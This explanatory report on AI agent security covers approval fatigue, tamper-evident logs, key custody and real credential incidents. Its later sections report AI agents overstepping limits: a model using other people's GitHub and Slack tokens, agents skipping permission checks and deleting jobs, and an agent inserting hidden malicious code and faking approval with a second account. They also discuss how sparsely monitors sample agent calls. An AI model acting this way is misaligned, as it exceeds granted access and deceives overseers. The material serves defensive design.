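The figure of 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report on the company's coding agent. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

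The setting may have lowered these numbers, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic was also comparing people with an automated check that it was making the default. Still, the dangerous commands were obvious, so the result is a serious problem for any gateway that relies on frequent approvals.

An agent that asks for approval too often can train its user to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST warned about this and compared it to an attack in which someone sends a victim login notifications until the victim approves one out of exhaustion. An approval given this way doesn't show that the user considered the action, so it loses much of its value as evidence of who was responsible.

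Other studies describe the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners became less careful with familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" does not show what the script will do.

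One response is to make each approval exact. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and it covers exactly the action that runs. They examined ten agent runtimes and found no approval record that outsiders could verify. For run 311, the approval prompt should therefore show the run, the hours and the operation in text that the gateway writes, because the agent might describe its own request inaccurately.

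Another response is to approve routine actions as a group. NIST mentions "flight plans", which a user approves before the agent starts. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety. *Options, Not Clicks* tested lasting permissions limited to a set area, such as one project folder, and participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts.

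Earlier research cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) shows that a permission given in advance may not fit the situation in which the agent later uses it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

Software can make many of the remaining decisions. A sandbox is an isolated environment with fixed limits, within which an agent can work without asking permission. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, although the protection depends on correct configuration. Anthropic's newer automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so review by a tired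 user would have added very little.

The automated check also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A developer can keep human approval for these cases only if they are rare. Anthropic checked roughly one billion agent decisions in August 2026. If one in 10,000 had needed approval, people would have received about 100,000 requests, and reviewing them at two minutes each would have occupied about 20 full-time employees that month. The illustrative policy has the engineer approve access to the activation records once, before the task starts, and requires two-person approval only for logging changes and tools that can alter a live model.

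### How entries protect one another

The access record should contain enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct the decision. The OpenID Foundation lists the items to record, including the agent, the person it worked for, the issuer of the permission, the permission's scope and time limits, any narrowing of the permission, and the final decision. *Mandato* (2026) proposes also recording the exact version of each mandate and the result of every check. The record should include refusals too, because an agent that is refused access one way may try another.

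To make edits visible, the logging service can link the entries with hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i and H is a hash function. Suppose entry 700 shows that instance 4,172 read run 298 without permission, and an intruder changes "298" to "311". The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the intruder also replaces the stored hash, the new one doesn't match the value used to compute the hash of entry 701. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses such a chain in an authorization service that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Its checking program starts at the first entry and reports where the chain breaks and whether an entry is missing or altered.

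An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash within seconds, so the logging service should sign the entries with a key that the agent, its runtime and the engineer cannot use. Ganesan's authenticator uses its evidence key for this. It can destroy the old private key after each scheduled replacement, so someone who steals the current key cannot forge signatures from before the replacement.

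The administrator of the logging service might still be able to delete the latest entries or sign a false history. Outside copies of the latest hash make this detectable. Ganesan would include the hash in every signed access request, so each service that an agent contacts would hold evidence of the log's earlier state. The authenticator would also periodically send the hash to an independent public register. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that outside copies matter because users of the log otherwise have to trust an operator that runs both the agents and the log.

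These methods reveal tampering but do not prevent it. Ganesan calls his records "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof", since an administrator can still stop the authenticator. Preventing tampering requires other measures, such as storage that blocks overwriting of a file until a set date. The developer also needs a backup to restore the original entry, and nobody will notice a broken chain unless someone checks it regularly.

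### One entry among a million

An outside evaluator may want proof that the log contains a particular entry. With a simple chain, the evaluator might have to check a million entries, most of them confidential. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

The logging service hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries a to h, the service can prove that entry c is present by providing three hashes: those of d, the pair a and b, and the group e to h. The evaluator hashes c, combines the result with each of these three hashes in order and compares the final hash with the published root.

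Each level of the hash tree halves the number of hashes, so a million entries need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and the proof consists of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A related proof shows that a later version of the log contains the whole earlier version unchanged. This stops an operator from showing different histories to two evaluators who compare their roots.

This technology is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained timestamps to Haber and Stornetta, and efficient proofs for tree-shaped logs to Crosby and Wallach. *Right to History* (2026) cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates of encrypted websites, uses Merkle trees to cover billions of them.

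### Events that never reached the log

A log can be intact but incomplete. If instance 4,172 reads run 298 through an old storage address that bypasses the gateway, the gateway records nothing, and every hash and signature in its log remains valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints over a party's own entries cannot show that the party did nothing else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its logging system's aims.

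*Mandato* makes the stronger claim that an auditor can verify both the integrity and the completeness of its log without trusting the operator. The checks it describes can show that nobody removed an entry after a checkpoint, but they cannot detect an action that was never logged. The claim is therefore too strong if "completeness" means that the log covers everything the agent did.

One authentic record of a read, together with a complete list of permissions, can show that an agent broke a rule, but to show that it never did, a developer needs independent records of every route to the data. For example, the storage service could keep its own log of every file it opens. If an investigator found 412 reads in that log but only 411 permissions at the gateway, one read would need an explanation.

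### Who may read the access record

The access record is itself sensitive. It may show which employee is under investigation, which unreleased model has a fault or which customer's data an incident exposed. An agent that can read it might learn which actions trigger an alert.

A reasonable arrangement would let engineers read entries about their own requests and let a security team search the whole record. Every search would create its own entry. Agents covered by the record would have no general access to it. The service can encrypt the entries, because the administrators who maintain the storage do not need to read them.

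*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the details of each event by default and can disclose events one at a time. An outside evaluator could receive the entry for run 311 and its Merkle proof without learning about the company's other runs. *Mandato* stores hashes of sensitive values and reveals the values later if necessary. Such a system has to add a secret random number to a value before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could hash "run 1", "run 2" and so on until one matched.

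*aiAuthZ* allows old data to be deleted without breaking the chain, because it calculates the chain from the decisions and from hashes of the contents rather than from the encrypted contents. After the retention period, the service erases the encrypted contents and adds an entry recording the deletion. The remaining record still proves that someone made a request and whether the system allowed it.

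### Traces that do not depend on an honest host

All of these logs rely on some part of the developer's system to report events accurately. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the host, the party that runs the agent's computer, is dishonest. The host might replace the model, change its instructions, or write an answer itself and attribute it to the agent.

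In this system, each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and a method for checking each of them. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document. As the agent works, the host collects a trace of its outputs, tool calls and results, with a proof for each step. A verifier accepts an output only if the proofs are valid and fit together.

The main prototype uses an agent that calls a commercial model over the internet. The host and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the model's provider, and neither can complete it alone. The notary does not see the text but signs a commitment to the conversation. The host can later reveal the model's answer without revealing its own API key.

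| Model | Direct call | First call with a notary | 32nd call with a notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold. That figure fits the start of a conversation better than the end, since the 32nd call took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as a direct call across the five models tested. The delay grows because each request resends the conversation so far, and the researchers suggest summarizing older messages to limit it. A proxy in a protected processor environment added no more than about 20%, but it has to handle the text unencrypted and depends on hardware that attacks such as TEE.fail have broken. A purely mathematical proof of the model's computation is still far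 too slow. One for a network with only 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds.

The proofs cover only the outputs the host chooses to show. A host could run the agent ten times, keep the answer it prefers and present a genuine proof for it. It could also delay an answer or present an old one, because the prototype does not prove when the exchange happened. The researchers suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random values. A verifier would also have to trust the notary and the model's provider, so the method would help an evaluator whose agent runs on a contractor's computer and calls a well-trusted model.

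A notary would help much less if the evaluator wanted to check an AI developer that runs its own model, because the developer would be both the host and the provider. The notary could confirm that the developer's server returned a certain text, but not which model produced it or whether the developer kept every activation record.

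## How are the master keys kept, replaced and recovered?

The gateway accepts instance 4,172's key because another key has certified it. That second key needs even stronger protection, because a thief who steals it can create new agents at will, while a thief with the instance's key can only impersonate one agent for a short time. Companies that run websites and cloud services already protect such keys with offline storage, special hardware and regular replacement. The examples below, which apply the same methods to AI instances, are hypothetical.

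### Three levels of keys

The developer installs the public half of a root key in every gateway. The root key signs certificates for a few issuing keys, which sign short-lived certificates for engineers and AI instances.

As in Arm's debug protocol, the middle level lets the root key stay offline, because the developer needs the root key only to create or replace an issuing key, perhaps a few times a year. An issuing key must be available at all times. If 30,000 agents each needed a new certificate every hour, the issuing service would sign about eight certificates a second.

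| Key | Where it might be | What a thief could do with it | How the developer would stop the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Offline device in a safe | Create issuing keys, and through them any engineer or instance | Install a new root key in every gateway |
| Issuing key for engineers | Hardware security module (HSM) on a restricted network | Pose as any engineer and approve tasks | Revoke the issuing key and give every engineer a new certificate |
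| Issuing key for instances | A separate HSM | Create false instances under any name | Revoke the issuing key and give every instance a new certificate |
| Key of instance 4,172 | Signer on the agent's server | Make the requests that this instance may make | Revoke it or wait for it to expire |

Separate issuing keys limit the damage only if the gateway properly links the two kinds of certificate. If engineer 86's mandate names only "instance 4,172", a thief with the issuing key for instances could certify a new key under that name and use the engineer's genuine mandate. If the mandate also contains a hash of the real instance's public key, the false certificate will not match it, and the thief would need the engineers' issuing key as well.

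### What an HSM can and cannot prevent

An HSM has no command that releases a private key in readable form, so an intruder who takes over the issuing server can't copy the key and use it elsewhere later. Some models also erase their keys when they detect that someone is opening the tamper-resistant case.

Until the developer removes the intruder, however, the HSM will sign whatever the server sends. An agent's own signer has the same limitation. If the HSM can make 1,000 signatures a second, an intruder who controls the server for ten minutes can obtain 600,000 certificates. If each is valid for a year, the intruder can keep using them long after losing access to the server.

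Some HSMs can run their owner's code inside the protected case. That code could limit each certificate to one hour and sign no more than 20 a second. An intruder who controlled the server for ten minutes could then get at most 12,000 certificates, all of which would expire within an hour of the last signature. The code would need a clock that the server can't change. Otherwise, the intruder could request one-hour certificates that start at different times over the next year.

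HSMs also break, so the developer needs a second device or an encrypted backup of the key. Whatever decrypts the backup is then as valuable as the original key. Giving it to only one person would make that person a target, and the developer could lose the key if that person died or left.

### Splitting a key among custodians

One solution is to divide the secret among several people, called custodians, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a 3-of-5 version, any three of the five custodians can recover the secret, but any two together learn nothing about it. This is better than cutting the secret into five pieces, because each piece would reveal part of the secret and losing any piece would make the whole unrecoverable.

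The method works because three points determine a curve of the form f(x) = s + ax + bx². The secret is s, the value of the curve at x = 0. The developer picks a and b at random and gives each custodian one point on the curve. All calculations are modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

A small example uses the prime 17, the secret 11 and the curve f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²:

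- f(1) = 19, which leaves the share 2
- f(2) = 37, which leaves the share 3
- f(3) = 65, which leaves the share 14

The fourth and fifth custodians receive 1 and 15. To recover the secret, the first three custodians multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results:

3·2 − 3·3 + 14 = 11

The multipliers depend only on which custodians take part. For example, the positions of the other two custodians, 2 and 3, give the first custodian a multiplier of 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3.

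If only the first two custodians cooperate, they can only express the secret as 3·2 − 3·3 + y = y − 3, where y is the missing share. Each of the 17 possible values of y gives a different secret, so they can't rule out any possible secret. A real system uses a prime of at least about 256 bits.

The choice of three is a compromise between theft and loss. Suppose each custodian has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year and is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three fall is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

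| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that too few custodians are present |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

A custodian's absence usually only delays recovery, since they may be back the next day. The secret becomes unrecoverable only if three shares are permanently lost.

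The theft figures are probably far too optimistic because the custodians are not independent. They may use the same model of laptop, keep their shares in the same building and report to the same manager. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one event exposes all five shares, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. A single fire or company trip could also make several shares unavailable at once. Having custodians in different cities, with different equipment and managers, would bring the real risk closer to the calculated figure.

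Shamir's basic method doesn't detect a false share. If the third custodian submitted 13 instead of 14, the result would be 10, with no sign of an error. When the secret is a private key, the custodians can check the result against the public key.

### Signing without reassembling the key

The custodians also have to combine their shares on some machine, and an intruder on that machine can copy the whole key. Threshold signing avoids this because no machine ever holds the complete key. Each custodian uses a share to compute part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts into the full signature. Some companies that store cryptocurrency already use threshold signing.

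The toy RSA key from earlier shows how two custodians can sign a message without revealing their shares of the key. Its private key was 7, and the signature on the message 4 was the remainder of 4⁷ divided by 33, which is 16. Suppose the key is split into shares of 3 and 4. The first custodian computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and the second computes 4⁴ = 256, which leaves 25. Multiplying these remainders gives 31 × 25 = 775, which again leaves 16. This version needs both custodians, but practical schemes use large random shares and can accept any three of five.

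Threshold signing would suit the root key, because the custodians could certify a new issuing key without exposing the root. Shamir's method is simpler and may be enough for a backup that the developer expects to use only after a disaster. Neither method protects against custodians who approve the wrong thing. If malicious software shows all three custodians a harmless certificate while their devices sign a different one, the signature is still valid. Each custodian should therefore check the certificate's hash on a separate device.

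### Replacing and cancelling keys

Rotation is the planned replacement of a key, whether or not anyone has stolen it. To rotate an issuing key without an interruption, the developer creates a new one and sends its certificate to every gateway. Once every gateway has the certificate, the issuing service starts signing with the new key. The gateways keep accepting the old key until the last certificate signed with it has expired, which takes an hour if certificates last an hour. The developer then removes the old key from every gateway. If someone forgets this step, a thief who has the old key can still sign certificates that the gateways accept.

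Revocation cancels a key early. The developer first has to discover the theft and then tell every gateway. The time for which a stolen credential stays useful is therefore

U = min(L, D + R)

where L is the credential's remaining life, D is the time until detection and R is the time the revocation takes to reach every gateway.

Suppose a thief copies two new credentials, one valid for an hour and the other for a year. The developer notices after 20 days, and the revocation takes two hours to spread. The thief can use the first credential for one hour and the second for 20 days and two hours. If the developer had noticed after ten minutes and the revocation had taken five, the thief could have used either one for only 15 minutes. A short lifetime therefore helps most when detection is slow, and thieves have good reason to avoid notice.

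The formula holds only if the thief can't return. A thief who is still on the agent's server can steal each new credential as it arrives, so the developer also has to find and close the route the thief used to get in.

According to NIST, lost or misused long-lived tokens have been the root cause of many serious security incidents, and some people who run short-lived agents give them longer-lived credentials. Stolen API keys for AI services are a recent example of this problem. People's credentials can last somewhat longer, because frequent logins interrupt their work. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend that customers end every session at least once a day.

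Keys stay in use for a long time partly because replacing them is risky. Rohatgi explains in lecture slides for a Stanford course that applications often break in unexpected ways when someone changes a key, which leads developers to choose longer and longer lifetimes. Some hardware contains a public key that nobody can update. Many systems are unprepared when a theft is finally discovered, so staff have to rush to revoke keys. Routine automatic rotation would reveal most of these problems before an emergency.

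A root key that has to last for decades is also at risk from quantum computers, since a large enough one could work out today's RSA private keys from the public ones. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) sets a goal of moving the company's critical products and services to quantum-resistant methods by 2029. An AI developer would need a way to install a new type of root key in its gateways before such a computer exists.

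### When the key service is down

*Foreword by Michael Wildpaner* notes that frequent key rotation makes any system that handles sensitive information depend on key management. If certificates last an hour and the service that issues them fails, all 30,000 agents lose access within an hour, and the engineers who have to repair the service may lose access too.

Google had a smaller failure of this kind in September 2012. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a company-wide announcement set off a series of failures in the password manager that employees used to share secrets, and how engineers eventually needed a power drill to recover.

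Companies prepare for such failures with emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. An AI developer could keep two hardware keys in sealed envelopes in separate safes, each with its own custodian. The gateways would require signatures from both keys and store the matching public keys locally, so they could check the signatures without contacting the failed service. Any use of the keys would set off an alarm through a channel that also doesn't depend on that service. The developer would also have to keep the safes' combinations and the instructions somewhere that stays accessible during the same failure.

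Afterwards, someone who did not take part should review every action, and the developer should replace both keys. arc42's *Least privilege*, part of a guide to software quality, gives an example rule in which each use needs an approved ticket, ends automatically within four hours and is reviewed within two business days. The developer should also rehearse the procedure, because a damaged key or a missing custodian is much less serious during a test.

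A developer may need emergency access to repair the key service or stop a harmful agent when the normal checks are not working. But this access is also a back door, because a thief or two dishonest custodians could use it to bypass the gateway at any time.

The balance depends on what the emergency keys can do. If instance 4,172 loses access to run 311's activation records for a day, the main harm is a late diagnosis. Losing the ability to stop a misbehaving agent for a day could be far worse. The emergency keys should therefore let people stop agents, pause training and repair the key service, but not read activation records or turn off logging. If a thief used them to stop work, the interruption would be expensive but obvious. No AI agent should be able to use the keys, since one of their main purposes is to stop agents.

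Repair access to the key service is the hardest to restrict, because someone who can repair the service may also be able to make it issue false certificates. Google has said it aims in the long term to remove direct human access to its production systems and have engineers work through tools that make predictable changes, with approval from several people. A similar tool could restart the issuing service or restore a known copy without giving the engineer full control of the server.

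### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, links the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

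Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The group could use it to make a valid token for any such account without the password. The key should not have worked for business or government email, but a second error allowed it to. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company began publishing its consumer and business public keys together in 2018. Its software library checked a token's signature but not whether the key was allowed to sign for that type of account. The email system's developers assumed that the library checked both. An activation gateway would have the same flaw if it accepted an otherwise valid certificate from an issuing key meant only for test agents.

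The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but technical difficulties delayed this. Staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand at the time, and they stopped entirely in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the process. The old key remained valid, and no automatic alert warned anyone how old the active keys were.

The first known misuse was on May 15, 2023. On June 15, the State Department noticed unusual access to its email in detailed logs that Microsoft included at the time only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, according to the Board's timeline. In the formula above, D was 31 days and R was nine, so the key was useful for at least 40 days. The true figure may be much higher, because nobody knows when the group stole the key and Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days.

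Microsoft and the Board agree on how the group used the key but disagree on how much is known about the theft. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left the key in a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory. It said that staff had moved the file to a debugging environment and that the group had probably taken it from there through an engineer's account. In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this explanation because it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the signing environment by mistake and that the group had reached it through a debugging environment.

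The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the theft happened. It also criticized Microsoft for not correcting the post until March 2024, although the company had told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate. The Board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Its case that the intrusion was preventable is strong even without an explanation of the theft, because the stolen key would have been useless if Microsoft had retired it on time.

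If Microsoft's hypothesis is right, the key leaked through a diagnostic file and a maintenance environment, both of which AI developers also use. An HSM would have kept the key out of the server's memory, and so out of any crash dump.

The Board found that other cloud companies already had stronger protections. Google, for example, recorded many of its tokens in a database when it issued them, so it could reject a forged token even if the signature was valid. An AI developer could do the same with instance certificates. Amazon used narrowly limited signing keys, and each signed request could authorize only one specific action. The Board recommended that cloud companies rotate keys automatically, for example every month, use separate keys for different customers, log all access to signing keys, and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. It also recommended HSMs where practical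 but accepted that traditional ones may not work at the largest scale.

Microsoft has since adopted many of these measures. *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company moved its token-signing keys to HSMs with automatic rotation, and the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines, which makes it harder for an intruder to take over the software that requests signatures. By November 2025, Microsoft had also moved about 95% of the signing machines for its business login service, and its standard libraries checked more than 94% of that service's tokens within the company. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes an Azure HSM with published firmware that outsiders can examine.

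These are Microsoft's own figures, and they measure how widely it has installed the protections rather than how well they resist attack. The changes would probably have stopped the 2023 intrusion, since automatic rotation would have removed the 2016 key and the updated libraries reject consumer keys for business accounts. They would be less effective against an intruder who controlled the signing service and could request new tokens from the HSM.

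## How have credentials to AI systems been lost or misused?

Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key, but most of the cases that AI organizations disclosed in 2026 involved simpler credentials, such as an API key or login token that someone had left exposed. The organizations usually acted quickly once they knew about a problem, but they took much longer to discover it. Sometimes they learned of it only when an outsider told them or they noticed the damage.

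### METR's stolen API key

In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal rented server, outside the organization's systems, and controlled them through a web page behind a Google login. METR (2026) describes the page's software as "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI model wrote it with little human review. A flaw in the software made the login check fail open, meaning that it let everyone in when it broke. The page gave no warning and stayed open to the internet for several days.

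The server held an API key for METR's account with a model developer. An attacker found the page, asked an agent for the key and received it. The attacker used the key over three weeks to run publicly available models. METR estimates this would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR the credits for free.

The free credits made the theft harder to notice. METR had no bill to check, and the developer offered no way to limit spending on such a key. METR's staff were also used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, because they often run large evaluations.

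A spending limit would probably have helped most. The attacker used about $29,000 of credits a day on average, so a limit of $5,000 would have stopped the theft within hours. Such a low limit on METR's whole account would have interrupted its evaluations, but METR could have sent this one project's requests through a proxy that counted them.

The proxy could also have held the key, so that the agent had no key to reveal. The attacker might still have run models through the compromised server, but only until METR shut it down. Short-lived keys would have been less useful, because the attacker had also set up lasting access to the server.

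One existing limit worked, in that neither the researcher nor the stolen key had access to unreleased models or confidential information. METR and its security consultant found no compromise beyond that key.

A small software company in Mexico had a similar loss in February. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), the company says someone used its Google API key to run up a bill of about $82,000 in roughly two days. It normally spent about $180 a month on AI, so even a spending limit of ten times that amount would have capped the bill at $1,800.

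Keys can also leak from a supplier that stores them for many customers. In May 2026, Braintrust, a platform for evaluating AI software, told all its customers to replace the API keys they had stored with it, because someone had broken into one of its Amazon cloud accounts. Secure Blink's *Braintrust confirms AWS cloud breach* (2026) reports that the company had confirmed one affected customer by then. Storing keys in a vault keeps them away from agents but also gathers them in one place. Braintrust depended on its customers to cancel the keys, so a stolen key could stay useful until its owner cancelled it.

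### The transcript viewer

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to access the most capable models. METR then saw the hackers use AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public websites. The hackers also tried to trick staff into giving up their logins.

During the same period, METR had an unrelated fault in its transcript viewer, a public website for reading records of its evaluations. Visitors' database queries were supposed to return only published data, but a bug made unpublished data accessible too. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but it mistakenly held some data in a category that METR uses for the outputs of private models and for reasoning text that developers normally hide. Of the cases disclosed in 2026, this is probably the closest to a leak of an AI developer's internal logs.

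An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any private data. METR had switched off the entry point when it first responded to the warning, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

Exploiting this did not require a stolen credential, because the viewer was a confused deputy that could read data its visitors were not entitled to see. Keeping the viewer's key in hardware would not have helped, since the viewer would still have used that key to fetch the data. The viewer itself needed narrower access. METR has since moved its public services to a separate environment, so that a mistake in one of them cannot expose internal data.

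Misplaced data would also be a problem for an activation gateway. If someone mistakenly stored an unreleased model's activations under run 311, instance 4,172 could open them with its valid permission.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

A few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. They did not obtain model weights or customer data.

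Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. By then, the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. In the formula for how long a stolen credential stays useful, D was about two weeks and R was at most 90 minutes. Instant revocation would have shortened their access by less than 0.5%.

Narrower permission would have been much more effective. If the key had given access only to the models needed for one labelling project, the contractors could have misused those models but not Mythos Preview. Moving the key into hardware would have stopped them from copying it, but the platform's flaw might still have let them send requests using it.

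The access was more serious because Mythos Preview ran on this route without the usual filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely and worries more about distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was investigating a claim that members of a private online forum had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. The month and route match the contractors' case, but that isn't enough to show they are the same incident.

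The labelling platforms also had a fault that lasted eleven months and involved no theft. An internal-only setting switched off the biological filters for about 50,000 outside workers, who had some 133 million exchanges with the models. It also switched off the record of anything the filters would have flagged. The workers had genuine accounts and were authenticated correctly, but the software gave them an exemption meant for internal use.

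Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It searched them with a model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The case is good evidence for keeping control over a protection separate from control over its log, since one wrong setting disabled both and nobody noticed for almost a year.

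### Agents that took other people's tokens

Some of the misuse came from developers' own agents, with no outside attacker. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during early internal use. The American Bazaar gives two examples. In one, the model used someone else's GitHub access token. In the other, it found a Slack token in its environment and used it to interact with systems it was not supposed to access.

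Anthropic interprets this as excessive eagerness to finish assigned tasks. It found no sign that the model had a hidden goal or tried to conceal such actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but its interpretation fits the reported evidence, since the assigned task is enough to explain why an agent would take a token to complete it.

The main failure was that the tokens were bearer credentials and the agent could access them. If the GitHub token had been tied to its owner's private key, the model could not have used the token without also getting signatures from that key.

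The Slack token is a different problem, because someone may have put it in the environment for the agent to use. In that case, the developer would have needed a token that allowed only the intended actions. Faster revocation would not have helped much in either example, because the agent could finish before anyone knew it had used the token.

Anthropic also changed its coding tool to reduce the model's excessive initiative. It found that prompt instructions reduced some of this behavior, but did not help when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. An instruction not to use other people's tokens is therefore worth including, but it cannot replace a permission check.

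### The agents that deleted other jobs

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's report, describes a more damaging incident from it. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster, a group of linked computers, that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with a setting that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover those agents either.

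One agent deleted a large number of jobs, and people noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record of what the agent did.

The agents apparently had legitimate access, so a hardware-held key would have identified them but not stopped them. A permission that let each agent delete only the jobs it had started would have prevented the damage, even if an agent was wrong about which jobs were its own. The cluster could enforce this by recording the key of the agent that started each job and requiring the same key to delete it. The cluster's log would then show which agent sent each command, even if no one had monitored the agent's text.

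Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the permission checks from being skipped, but acknowledges that its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters.

Even where monitoring exists, it may check only a small sample. According to rud.is, the monitor that reads both the input to a model and the model's output covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. (Another monitor, which reads only the output, covers more.) If the monitor picks each call independently with probability r, the chance that it sees at least one of n bad calls is

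1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the monitor samples 25% of calls, it has a 94% chance of sampling at least one of ten bad calls. At 0.2%, the chance is only 2% for ten bad calls and 18% for a hundred. The lower rate could reveal common behavior, such as agents searching for tokens every day, but it would nearly always miss a single theft. A gateway avoids this problem because it has to check every request.

### A second account as a false approver

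An agent can also misuse identities it creates itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one security challenge 122 times across several models. It had removed the models' normal safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized action against real targets.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Giving each account its own hardware-held key would not have prevented the false approval, because the same agent would have used both keys. For maintenance interfaces, a developer should probably accept approvals only from employees whose identities it has checked in person.

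### Millions of secrets in public code

GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets such as passwords, API keys and access tokens, publishes the largest regular count of exposed credentials. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found about 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025, up from about 21 million in 2024 and 11 million in 2021. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81% in 2025.

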